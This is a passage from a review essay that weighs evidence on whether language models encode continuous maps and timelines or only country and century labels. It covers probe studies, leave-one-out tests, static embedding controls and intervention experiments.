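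The theory's tests on years also cover a shorter period than the 1525 to 2524 range that Li and colleagues used. The test of the curve's shape covers 1700 to 2020, and the probe tests cover 1900 to 2020. Even between 1700 and 2020, the fitted curve describes the average score for each gap across all periods, so it could hide differences between them.

Even within that range, the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the large number of Wikipedia articles about the wars. Heavy coverage of a period can therefore distort the timeline around it.

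A more gradual departure could produce the compression. Writers may date recent events to the year but describe the seventeenth century in general terms, so that a passage about 1605 is nearly as likely to mention 1640 as 1615. This would make σ larger for remote years. Under the latent-variable model, a possible reason is that fewer words are likely to be tied to particular years in the remote past. If σ were 200 instead of 50, the squared distance for a ten-year gap would fall from 0.36 to 0.10. But matching the 29-fold difference in Li and colleagues' formula would take a σ of about 1,600 years, so a larger σ could explain moderate compression more easily than full logarithmic compression.

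The cap on the scores could also contribute. A text that mentions one remote year is probably about history and likely to mention others, so remote years may appear together far more often than chance predicts. Suppose remote years appear together 50 times as often as chance predicts when they are close together and 20 times as often when they are further apart. Their scores are nearly equal, at 1.92 and 1.81. If the corresponding ratios for recent years are 5 and 2, the scores are 1.33 and 0.67. The ratio falls by the same factor for both groups, but the embedding separates the recent years much more clearly. This applies to embeddings built from these capped scores, and a language model may not have a similar limit.

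Researchers could test these explanations without a language model by measuring the curve separately for each century in a public collection of training text. If σ is the same in the seventeenth century as in the twentieth, and remote years don't crowd against the cap, then co-occurrence between years probably isn't what compresses the remote past.

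## Whether models encode positions or only countries and centuries

Word counts alone yield a crude map, so a language model could learn a better one. But a model might store only which country each place is in, and a linear probe could still produce a world map from that. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this concern about their own results, and it is the basis of the no-map reading.

### How labels can pass for a map

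Suppose a model's activations contain a separate signal for each country, which is 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. The signals are unrelated, so the one for Portugal is no more like the one for Spain than the one for Japan. When researchers fit a latitude probe, the best weight for each country's signal is that country's average latitude:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c w_c\, s_c, \qquad w_c = \text{average latitude of country } c$$

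Here *s*_c is the signal for country *c*. For any given place, only one signal is 1, so the prediction is always the average for its country. On the resulting map, every French town sits at the same spot in the middle of France. Portugal appears next to Spain only because the researchers' coordinates put it there.

A map that encoded only countries would score very well. Barenholtz predicted the position of each held-out place from the average location of its true country, and got an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. The probe on Llama-2-7B got 0.88 for both. Countries are small compared with the distances between them, so country alone explains nearly all the variance in position.

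Predicting historical figures' dates from the century alone gives an R² that rounds to 1.00, because dates spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of about 29 years, while the standard deviation for the whole list is over 400. A high R² is therefore not enough to show that a model encodes specific locations and dates rather than only countries and centuries.

### Leaving out a country or a century

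To test whether the model stores positions or only unrelated country labels, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time, fitted the probe to all the others, and applied it to the missing one. If the model stores positions, the probe should put the missing country's places roughly where they belong. If the model stores only labels, the probe should put them all near the average of the map, because the missing country's label never appears during fitting and gets no weight.

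The table shows the results for Llama-2-70B. The scores are proximity errors, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| List | Group left out | Error when included | Error when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
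| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for world places more than doubled but stayed well below 0.5, which rules out completely unrelated country labels. However, 0.5 is a lenient standard, because the middle of the map lies near the Mediterranean and a probe that put every missing country there would have an error below 0.5 for Italy.

Larger models did not do much better on groups left out of the fit. For world places, the error on these groups was 0.170 in the smallest Llama-2 and 0.164 in the largest. For US places, the largest model was clearly better than the smallest on states included in the fit (0.121 against 0.144) but barely better on states left out (0.188 against 0.192). So most of the larger model's advantage on US places appears only when researchers supply each state's position by including it in the fit.

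Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the countries left out of the probe's training data and found that the probe had usually put them in the right direction but not in the right place. They call this "weak evidence" that the model has learned spatial features of its own, and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They also concede that geographic labels at several levels could produce the same result.

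A small calculation shows how. Suppose each activation contains one label for the country and another, equally strong, for the region. Let *m*_c be the distance of country *c* from the centre of the map along one coordinate, and let *w* be the weight on the region's label. To place a country correctly, the probe must give the country's own label the remaining weight, *m*_c − *w*. A light ridge penalty then picks the value of *w* that makes the sum of squared weights smallest:

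$$w^2 + \sum_{c=1}^{n}(m_c - w)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \frac{n}{n+1}\,\bar{m}$$

Here *n* is the number of countries in the region that remain in the fit, and *m̄* is their average distance from the centre. The fit can place a missing country only by its region's label. If researchers leave out Peru but keep nine other South American countries, the fit puts Peruvian places 90% of the way from the centre of the map to the average position of those nine. It gets their direction right but not their location, even though the model in this example stores no positions.

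The result for historical figures doesn't settle the question, although it looks stronger because leaving out a century hardly changed the error. The probe on Llama-2-7B typically misses a date by about 95 years, so a missing century leaves a gap no wider than the usual error. A model that labelled people by dynasty, religious order or artistic movement would also pass the test, because these run across the turn of a century.

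### A control without a language model

Barenholtz measured how much of the map a probe could recover from static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. The study averaged the embeddings of the words in each name, using the same world places and historical figures, and fitted the same kind of probe to the averages. Three embedding systems gave an R² between 0.42 and 0.59, far below Llama-2 and no better than the scores of about 0.6 that Garg got from spelling alone.

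Averaging gives Athens in Georgia and Athens in Greece the same numbers, so Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own fixed list of numbers. Training adjusts each list to predict which other articles the article is linked with and which words appear around links to it. These *entity vectors* reached an R² of 0.79 for both coordinates and 0.80 for year of death.

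The table compares the methods on the 5,984 held-out places and 4,707 people that have an entity vector. Where a cell has two numbers, they are for latitude and longitude.

| Source of the numbers | R², places | Median error (km) | Correlation within countries | R², people | Median error (years) | Correlation within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 175 | 0.04 |
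| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.65 | 150 | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 109 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 124 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 84 | 0.12 |

The entity vectors predict year of death about as well as Llama-2-7B does. For places, they match Pythia's R², but Pythia's typical error is half as large. R² squares the errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent can cancel out many small improvements. Pythia's map is therefore much more precise than the entity vectors' map, and Llama-2's is more precise still.

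The comparison also favours the entity vectors because they start from the right article, whereas a language model has to infer from the name alone which Athens is meant. Their other advantage is that they come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the list of places. Barenholtz therefore offers them as proof that fixed word associations can support most of this decoding, and doesn't claim that language models lack a model of the world.

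Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to place names changes steadily with longitude or latitude, to see what a probe on static embeddings could be using. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places were closer to "ucla", "purdue" and "anaheim". Southern places were closer to "mozambican", "australians" and "dengue". The northern words, which include "theorem" and "xerox", have no clear interpretation. Barenholtz picked these words because they had the strongest correlations out of nearly 16,000, so they are only illustrations, but they show how a probe can get longitude partly right by distinguishing American text from British and Commonwealth text.

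Country names contributed most to the geographic signal in GloVe embeddings. When Barenholtz removed the directions that these names occupy, R² for latitude fell from 0.47 to about 0.37, three times the drop from removing directions based on similar random words. Most of the signal remained, so it doesn't depend on country names alone.

### Order inside countries and centuries

A model with only country labels would put Lille and Marseille in the same place. The within-group correlation tests for this by subtracting each country's average from the predicted and true values. It then measures how well the remainders match, and a model with only country labels would score 0.

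On the slightly larger set of places that GloVe covers, Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Within centuries it scored 0.12. Barenholtz concludes that language models do better than static embeddings mostly at putting places in the right country and people in the right century.

These numbers look low, but even a true map would score low if it were blurry. Suppose the probe shrinks and scatters its predictions to the same extent inside groups as between them. If *w* is now the share of the true variation that lies inside groups, the least-squares results for shrinkage imply a within-group correlation of about

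$$r = \sqrt{\frac{wR^2}{wR^2 + 1 - R^2}}$$

Only 0.4% of the variation in year of death lies within centuries. The formula gives 0.12 for Llama-2, whose R² is 0.78, and 0.10 for Pythia, and both match the observed values. A continuous but blurry timeline would therefore produce the same weak order within centuries, so this weak order isn't evidence that the models sort people by century.

The result for places is different, because Llama-2's recovered map depends more on country, and less on position within the country, than blurring alone can explain. About 4% of the variation in latitude and 3% in longitude lies inside countries, so an evenly blurred map would score about 0.48 for latitude and 0.42 for longitude. Llama-2's map scores well below that, at 0.35 and 0.23.

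The probe could still be causing that. Nearly all of the squared error comes from placing countries, so fitting the probe produces weights that separate countries well, but those weights may add noise to positions within each country. The ridge penalty may also make neighbouring towns harder to tell apart.

Barenholtz tested whether models encode more than a place's country by predicting each activation from the country and subtracting the prediction, which is roughly the country's average activation. A new probe fitted to what was left had an R² of 0.01 or less. This would happen even with a perfect map, because only 3 to 4% of the variation is within countries.

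The new probe, however, ordered places within countries much better. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. For Pythia, it rose from 0.20 to 0.47 for latitude and from 0.12 to 0.49 for longitude. The activations therefore contain much more detail than the original probe's map shows. This is the study's best evidence against the idea that models store only country labels.

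Static embeddings such as GloVe also capture some of this detail. When Barenholtz also removed whatever GloVe could predict beyond the country, Llama-2's correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing a random part of the same size left them at 0.54 and 0.52. So a weighted sum of GloVe's numbers can't account for most of the order within countries. For historical figures, the correlation within centuries was only 0.13 after the labels were removed, and removing the GloVe part cut it to 0.03.

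A correlation of 0.55 could come from state and province labels rather than positions, because such labels would also order places within a country, and many names on the list include one. Large countries also dominate the score, since a place 20 degrees from its country's average counts 400 times as much as a place one degree away. Sorting American places by state could therefore account for much of the result. Repeating the test with state and province labels removed as well would show whether any finer order remains.

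Studies of places within countries have not settled this question. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, studied Mistral-7B's activations for places within the United Kingdom, Italy and four US states. They measured spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to have similar values, and found features of the activations with clear spatial patterns. But their prompts named the province or state, so the patterns could again come from those labels rather than from encoded positions.

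### Leaving out a continent

Barenholtz also ran a harder version of the missing-country test by leaving out whole continents. The table gives the median errors in degrees. When the probe was trained on places from every continent, Llama-2-7B's errors were 3 degrees of latitude and 8 degrees of longitude.

| Continent left out | GloVe | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 24.7 / 32.9 | 19.5 / 16.9 |
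| Americas | 19.1 / 141.9 | 26.6 / 152.5 |
| Asia | 12.0 / 76.9 | 6.5 / 70.3 |
| Europe | 37.8 / 38.7 | 34.4 / 23.6 |
| Oceania | 61.2 / 168.2 | 54.4 / 147.8 |

Across the five continents combined, the predictions were worse than always guessing the average location. An error of 152 degrees would move Chicago to the longitude of Afghanistan. When the probe is fitted to the other continents, nothing in its weights indicates that the Americas lie to the west.

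This shows that recovering an accurate map depends on the researchers supplying coordinates from every continent. It doesn't show that the model has no map, because the test requires the probe to extrapolate. Almost every place outside the Americas lies between about 20° W and 180° E, so a probe fitted without the Americas has to predict longitudes far outside that range to place them.

Even a perfect globe inside the model would fail here. Imagine places spread evenly along the equator from 20° W to 180° E, with activations that contain the exact globe coordinates cos θ and sin θ for each longitude θ. The weighted sum that best predicts longitude from these is

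$$\hat{\theta} = 80^\circ + 77^\circ \sin(\theta - 80^\circ)$$

Within the fitted range, a straight-line formula for longitude on a perfect globe is never more than about 24 degrees off. But it places a point at 90° W at 67° E, an error of 157 degrees, because a straight line can't follow a circle. Llama-2's errors on the Americas are about as large as those the formula would make on a perfect globe.

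The globe can't explain the table's error of 148 degrees for Oceania, because the same calculation gives only about 85. An error of 148 degrees would put much of Australia near the Greenwich meridian, which suggests that the probe locates Australian places as if they were British or American.

Africa is a better test because other continents cover almost all of its latitudes and longitudes, so the probe doesn't have to extrapolate beyond them. Llama-2's latitude error was still 19.5 degrees, or over 2,000 km, compared with 3 degrees in the ordinary test. If the model used one coordinate system for the whole world, and a weighted sum could recover it, the probe should have placed Africa closer to its true position. GloVe's errors for Africa were larger in both latitude and longitude, so something in Llama-2's representations carries over to Africa that is missing from averaged word vectors.

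For historical figures, Barenholtz divided the list into five periods with about equal numbers of people and fitted the probe with each period left out in turn. Llama-2's median errors were 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest, where the probe had to extrapolate. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, the probe had data from before and after the period, and the median error was 97 years. Guessing the average date of everyone else would miss most of these people by more than 250 years. Because the probe was fitted without two centuries of data, this result is much stronger evidence of a continuous timeline than one from leaving out a single century.

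Part of that continuity comes from vocabulary, since GloVe's error for the same period was 183 years. But Llama-2 also did better than the entity vectors, with an R² of 0.19 over all five periods, compared with −0.27. The two were nearly equal in an ordinary test, where the probe had seen people from every period.

Feuerstein and colleagues found the same difference between filling gaps and extrapolating when they ranked daily news by date. An axis built from examples close to the target dates worked better than one built for the whole period, and they conclude that such an axis captures local order rather than an absolute scale. A curved timeline like the one word co-occurrence produces would give the same result, because a straight axis follows a curve only for a short distance.

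Barenholtz ran these tests on models with at most seven billion parameters. Gurnee and Tegmark's results for missing countries suggest that size alone doesn't help much, but nobody has published results of the continent test for a model as large as those now in use.

### A map from a few places

Feuerstein and colleagues built a latitude axis and a longitude axis for a Google embedding model, using just two pairs of places for each. They then ranked well-known sites, including Stonehenge and Machu Picchu, along both axes. The correlation with true position was 0.80 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. If the map came from the probe, a method using so few coordinates should have failed to recover one.

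For the sites to fall in this order, places in the same part of the world must already have similar embeddings. If each country had its own independent signal, a site in any country outside the chosen pairs would score about zero on both axes, and the order would be random.

Similarity between broad regions would be enough to produce this result, though, since sorting sites by continent gets most of the order of longitudes right. Names can also cause errors. The method placed the Statue of Liberty far from New York, perhaps because the statue has many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words. An embedding model trained to compare texts may also arrange places differently from a model trained to continue them.

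### Between labels and coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark guess that the model uses something between labels and coordinates, which they call a discretised hierarchical mesh. The model would represent each place as a mixture of nearby reference points at several levels of detail. A town between Lyon and Geneva might be strongly "Europe", partly "France" and partly "Switzerland", and at the finest level 60% "Lyon" and 40% "Geneva". They expect larger models to have more reference points and finer levels, down to the neighbourhoods of a city.

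The mesh differs from a set of labels because membership is a matter of degree, so the model can represent a town as lying between two others. The mesh also explains why a probe can fail on a region missing from its training data. The probe has to learn where each reference point lies from locations the researchers supply, so it can't locate points that appear only in that region.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in animals. Each place cell in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, fires when the animal is in one small region, and together the cells cover the space around it. The combination of active cells gives the animal's location, although no single cell encodes a coordinate. If language models work the same way, researchers should find many features that each respond to one area and overlap with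 their neighbours.

The evidence for this is still thin. Modell found functions for single US states, but these would fit plain labels just as well. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a group of features in Mistral-7B that responds to cities, countries and continents, with cities and countries in separate areas of a plot. This fits a system with several levels, but the prompts named each city's country and continent, and the separation of cities from countries doesn't show whether neighbouring cities are close together in the model's representation.

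A method from Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, could compare labels and positions directly. Researchers first write down the distance *d*ᵢⱼ that each hypothesis predicts between items *i* and *j*. For pure labels, the distance is 0 within a group and 1 between any two groups. For a line or a circle, it depends on how far apart the items are. The method then looks for a weighted combination *W* of the activations *x* that reproduces those distances, and scores it on new items by

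$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert Wx_i - Wx_j\rVert - d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}$$

Tiblias and colleagues gave three small models sentences about people doing things on particular dates. When the question was who acted first, a circle of dates fitted the activations best in all three models. When the question was about a season, separate clusters fitted best, although the sentences had the same form. So a model can represent both a position and a label for the same item, and which one is more prominent depends on the task. For the world map, the same test would compare how well country clusters and distances on a globe fit the activations.

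Answers from newer models show a similar mixture. *GPSBench* gave 14 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the coordinates of a city and asked which city it was. Depending on the model, 59 to 97% of answers had the right country, 26 to 73% the right state or province, and 1 to 23% the right city. Moving the coordinates by around a kilometre made little difference. *GPSBench* takes this as a sign that the models aren't recalling memorised coordinates, but a model that encoded only countries and provinces would be affected just as little, because moving a point by a kilometre rarely takes it across a border.

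Some mistakes look like those of a model that locates cities by country. The models in *GPSBench* tended to put Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, as Canada is north of the United States, although Portland is almost two degrees further north. On questions of this type, they scored 70%, and 100% once the prompt included the coordinates. If all the questions work like the Portland one, a model that knew only where the countries were would have scored close to zero. The test has only 22 questions, split among several types of error, but it suggests that models know more about where well-known cities are than which country they are in, though they sometimes still rely on the country.

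## Whether models use the map when they answer

A distortion in a recovered map can cause a wrong answer only if the model uses the positions that the probe recovers. The later layers might use something else, such as a memorised sentence. Similarly, Cacioli found that two models encoded durations in order but couldn't compare them. To test whether a model uses its map, researchers can change the activations and see whether the output changes. They can also check whether the map's errors appear in the model's answers.

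### Changing one neuron at a time

Gurnee and Tegmark searched the Llama-2 models for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's. If the match is in a neuron's input weights, the neuron responds to location or date. If it is in the output weights, which set the direction of what the neuron adds to the activation, the neuron changes the location or date that the probe predicts. The closest matches were fairly good probes by themselves. The researchers used the fitted probe to find these neurons, but the neurons' weights came only from training on text.

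One of them, neuron 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B (L19.3610), had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Gurnee and Tegmark tested it with prompts about a famous song, a film and a book. Each prompt named the work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", so that the next token would give the decade. They fixed the neuron at a range of values and tracked the five most likely next tokens, and did the same with nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison. Changing L19.3610 alone changed the predicted decade for all three works. They present the results as a chart and don't report an average effect.

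They also fixed neurons at zero, one at a time, while Llama-2-7B processed Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they listed the ten predictions whose loss rose most. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token, so a rise of 0.69 means this probability has halved.

For the space neuron L20.7423, the prediction that worsened most was "Europe", in a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The loss rose by 1.97, so the probability fell to about a seventh of what it was. "Europe" was the next token in five of the ten cases. For another space neuron, L20.7573, all ten cases were about climate, and seven were codes such as "Aw" (tropical savanna).

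These results show that single neurons can matter a lot for particular predictions, but they do not show that the model reads coordinates from those neurons. A neuron that only labelled places as European would also help to predict "Europe", and one that only labelled places as tropical would help to predict the climate codes.

The time neuron, L19.3610, is also hard to interpret. When Gurnee and Tegmark removed it, only two of the ten tokens whose loss rose most were digits of a year. Most of the others came from titles of songs and albums. The largest rise in loss was 1.08, which cuts a token's probability to about a third of what it was. The neuron may help the model choose titles from the right era as well as dates. Lists of the ten worst cases also don't show how much a neuron matters on typical text.

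Gurnee and Tegmark note that models usually spread a feature over many neurons, so a single neuron is generally the wrong thing to study. They treat the individual neurons they found as a lower limit on how well the models represent space and time. Van Adrichem and colleagues found better evidence that a model uses its timeline. When they changed a year's value along a direction they had found in OLMo 2, the tense of the next verb usually changed. But choosing a tense only requires distinguishing past years from future ones.

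### Moving cities across the map

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, changed the whole activation instead of one neuron. They fitted probes to two small models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2, then repeatedly adjusted a city's activation so that the probe would place the city closer to its true location:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \frac{\partial L(f(h_t),\, y)}{\partial h_t}$$

Here *h*ₜ is the activation after *t* steps, *f* is the probe, *y* is the city's true position and *L* is the probe's error. The fraction is the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. Subtracting it moves the city towards its true position on the recovered map, and adding it moves the city away.

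In the main test, GPT-Neo had to complete a sentence such as "Paris is located in the country of". Chen and colleagues changed the layer 12 activation at the last token of the city's name, for 80 steps, then let the remaining layers run normally. The table shows the effect on the model's answers. The last row gives the change in the logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability.

| Measure | Moved towards the true position | Moved away |
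|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | +0.0018 | about −0.50, to nearly 0 |
| Share with the right country in the top five | +0.0035 | about −0.70, to nearly 0 |
| Average logit of the right country | +0.0118 | −9.25 |

The improvement was statistically reliable over 100 repetitions, but it amounts to about two more correct answers per thousand. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-Neo was already doing about as well as it could. But the size of the drop implies that the model had been getting only about half the answers right. If misplaced cities had caused many of its mistakes, correcting their positions should have helped more.

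Part of the asymmetry probably comes from the method. Suppose that the probe uses squared error and that each step towards the true position cuts the distance by 5%. After 80 steps, less than 2% of the distance remains, and the activation barely moves after that. But 80 steps in the other direction, each adding 5%, make the distance about 50 times as large. A city that started 1,000 km from its true position would end up about 50,000 km away, which is more than the Earth's circumference.

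An activation that extreme may be unlike anything the model normally produces, and it could ruin the answer for reasons unrelated to geography. Chen and colleagues also used probes that measured distance on a globe, where errors can't grow this way, but they don't make clear which kind of probe produced the collapse. They also don't report a control with random changes of the same size for this test.

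They did include random changes in another test. They trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the model's last-layer activations. Moving cities towards their true positions improved the classifier's accuracy, moving them away reduced it, and random changes made no difference. When they moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the classifier's answer.

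General damage wouldn't favour South America, so the result shows that the change carried geographic information. However, a model with only country labels could give the same result. The probe's direction would then be a weighted sum of those labels, and moving Tokyo along it would strengthen the labels of South American countries.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains that a model uses a piece of information if making it worse harms the model's answers. If making the information more accurate improves the answers, errors in the original mattered. By this standard, Chen and colleagues have some evidence that GPT-Neo uses location, but very little that errors on its recovered map cause its mistakes. Some of those errors come from the probe's own shrinkage, and "correcting" them would move cities whose locations the later layers had been using correctly.

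Interventions can have much larger effects on answers. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) shifted the positions of objects in scenes described by a prompt, and the model's answer changed to match in 446 of 600 cases. The success rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5% for "behind". A similar breakdown by direction would be useful for maps, because a model could use latitude but not longitude.

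### Maps drawn from answers

Researchers can also draw a map from a model's answers alone. Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, asked LLaMA-13B for the distances between 93 US cities. They then used multidimensional scaling to estimate each city's position from those distances and the known positions of the other cities. The average error was 347 km, compared with 190 km with the true distances and 1,440 km with random ones.

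Counting how often two cities appeared in the same sentence of a large web collection gave an error of 1,237 km. Bhandari and colleagues see the gap between this error and the model's as evidence that the model's knowledge goes beyond co-occurrence. But the comparison is weak because direct counts ignore the other words that appear with both names, and the months experiment showed that these words carry much of the information.

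Another method is to ask the model about coordinates instead of names. The experimenter asks whether each point on a grid covering the globe is on land or water. With a point every two degrees, this takes 16,200 questions. The experimenter then shades each point on a map by the model's probability of "land" divided by its combined probability of "land" and "water".

The maps vary greatly with model size. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, draws land everywhere. The seven-billion-parameter model draws three rounded masses, roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania should be. Larger models add Africa and South America, and the best draw recognisable coastlines. Many of these still draw the Indian Ocean poorly and join Madagascar to Africa, even when they show New Zealand as separate.

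The smoothness of the early land masses is one argument for an internal map. If a model had only memorised the coordinates of particular cities, its map should have spots of land around those cities and gaps between them. Rounded continents suggest that the model treats nearby points as similar.

The model may instead be recalling coordinates, since its training text contains huge numbers of them in Wikipedia articles and geographic databases. *GPSBench* tested exact recall by giving models a city's name and one of its two coordinates and asking for the other. Only 8.3% of the answers were within a tenth of a degree, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 12.4%. The models therefore hadn't memorised these records precisely. But deciding whether a point is on land rarely requires that much precision, so a rough memory of many coordinates could still be enough.

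The smoothness of the land masses doesn't show that the model uses its internal map either. A network with limited capacity that learns from scattered examples tends to fill the gaps smoothly, whether it is predicting land from coordinates or prices from house sizes. The smooth masses are good evidence that the model generalises between coordinates, but the questions contain no place names, so the answers aren't evidence that it uses the positions that probes recover from place names.

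The coordinates themselves can also distort the map. One Qwen2.5 map has a faint cross where the latitude and longitude are the same number, a pattern unrelated to geography. Further training can change the map too. A Qwen2.5 model adapted for coding produced a much worse map than the original model. An error on a land-or-water map could therefore come from how the model handles numbers or chooses its answer.

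To connect the two kinds of map, researchers could take a model that joins Madagascar to Africa and check whether its recovered map places Malagasy towns too close to Mozambique. If the recovered map places them correctly, the error comes from somewhere else.

### Directions between cities

People also make systematic mistakes about geography. In *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations*, Stevens and Coupe (1978) asked people in San Diego to draw a line showing the direction to Reno, Nevada. Most drew it to the northeast, but Reno is northwest of San Diego. Stevens and Coupe proposed that people remember where the states are and which state each city is in, rather than the position of every city. Nevada is mostly east of California, so people infer that Reno is east of San Diego.

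Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B this question and 13 similar ones, ten times each. For seven of the questions, reasoning from the cities' states, countries or continents would suggest the wrong answer. The other seven were meant for comparison.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
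| Misleading questions | 16% | 33% | 7% |
| Comparison questions | 86% | 86% | 89% |
| San Diego to Reno | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Fulman and colleagues report overall scores that are slightly too low, apparently because they divided by 15 questions instead of 14. Their counts give 51%, 59% and 48%.

The gap between the two sets is large, but part of it comes from the choice of questions. The true directions in the misleading questions were on average 12 degrees from due north, south, east or west, compared with 19 degrees in the comparison questions. It is harder to tell southwest from northwest when the answer is almost due west. Fulman and colleagues point out that accuracy generally fell as these angles shrank, and that most wrong answers still had the nearest main direction right.

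Three of the misleading questions also have a second defensible answer. On a flat map, Philadelphia is slightly south of due west from Rome, so the expected answer was "southwest". But the shortest route over the globe starts out about 31 degrees north of west, which makes "northwest" reasonable. The same problem affects the routes from Monaco to Chicago and from Portland, Oregon, to Toronto. None of the three models ever gave the expected answer to any of these questions. Without them, GPT-4 scored 58% on the misleading questions, GPT-3.5 28% and Llama-2 13%. These scores are still well below the comparison scores, but they come from only four questions.

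One of GPT-4's failures on the comparison questions supports the idea. It got the direction from New York to Quito wrong all ten times, usually answering "southeast". Quito is west of New York, although most of South America is east of New York.

GPT-4 could give the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto and still get the direction between them wrong, so a model can have accurate information without using it to answer. When *GPSBench* included the coordinates in the prompt, newer models corrected their errors about countries, as described earlier, and their accuracy on questions about continents rose from 50% to 100%. But accuracy stayed at 0% on questions that test rotation bias, the tendency to straighten slanted geography, which leads people to place Berkeley northeast of Stanford when it is northwest. More accurate positions alone therefore wouldn't fix every wrong direction.

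A model that reasons from countries may not need a map. It could store "Toronto is in Canada" and "Canada is north of the United States" as separate facts and combine them to answer a question. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) found something similar for relationships stated in a prompt. The paper compares two prompts. Alice has a daughter called Beth in one and a mother called Beth in the other, and in both, Beth has a daughter called Carol.

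Qin and colleagues copied the activations for the second relationship from one prompt into the other. If a model had already worked out Carol's place in the family as it processed the text, those activations would also have carried her relationship to Alice from the original prompt. Instead, the models mostly combined Alice's relationship to Beth from one prompt with Beth's relationship to Carol from the other, although family trees had more exceptions than the other tasks. This suggests that the models store separate links and combine them when they answer. The facts came from the prompt, so a model might handle geography learned in training differently.

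A distorted map could also produce the errors that Fulman and colleagues found. Suppose a model places each city partway between its true latitude and the average for its country. If the average is 39° N for the United States and 49° N for Canada, moving Portland and Toronto 16% of the way towards those averages puts Toronto north of Portland. Llama-2-7B's recovered map does depend more on country than simple blurring would explain. The wrong answers alone therefore can't show whether a model ignores an accurate map or uses a distorted one.

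### Does the same distortion appear in both?

No published study appears to have shown that a distortion in a model's activations predicts the same distortion in its answers. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts earlier research into tests of what models answer and studies of their internal representations, and most of the evidence comes from work that does only one of the two.

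Probes and models' answers both tend to be less accurate for South Asia and South America. In *GPSBench*, scores on tasks that relied on knowledge of places differed by 16 percentage points between the best and worst regions, while scores on calculating distances from given coordinates differed by less than nine. This suggests that the regional gap comes mainly from what models know about places, not from their arithmetic. But a shortage of text about a region could harm the recovered map and the answers separately, so the shared weakness doesn't show that one causes the other.

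Names shared by several places cause large errors on recovered maps, and they can also affect a model's answers. When Bhandari and colleagues asked LLaMA-13B to name places near "Albany" without giving a state, its answers clustered around both Albany, New York, and Albany, California. Again, the model could confuse the two cities before it computes any position, which would affect both the map and the answer.

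A few studies come closer by examining both the map and the answers in the same model. Chu and colleagues trained three models on descriptions of locations in Los Angeles and London, then asked them to describe areas left out of the training. Some versions received each location as written coordinates, and others as a list of 144 numbers that changes gradually from place to place. Descriptions were scored for similarity to the real ones. In the left-out parts of Los Angeles, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.552 with the list and 0.533 with written coordinates, while copying the nearest known descriptions scored 0.521. The list's advantage over written coordinates was smaller for the other models, and only 0.003 for Gemma-4-12B.

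The activations of the models that received the lists also formed more connected areas when plotted on a map. So better organised activations went with slightly better answers about new places, but the form of the input could have caused both. Chu and colleagues didn't test whether the places a probe misplaced were also the ones the model described badly.

*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) has a similar gap. It trained a model on the relative positions of places and found a map-like arrangement in its activations, but didn't fully analyse how the model used that arrangement to answer. *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026) intervened by copying activations from prompts with the word "near" into prompts with a stated distance. This changed the output strongly, especially when the stated distance was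 hundreds of miles. The result helps locate where a model processes the relation between places, but doesn't show whether errors in their mapped positions affect its answers.

### An experiment that would connect them

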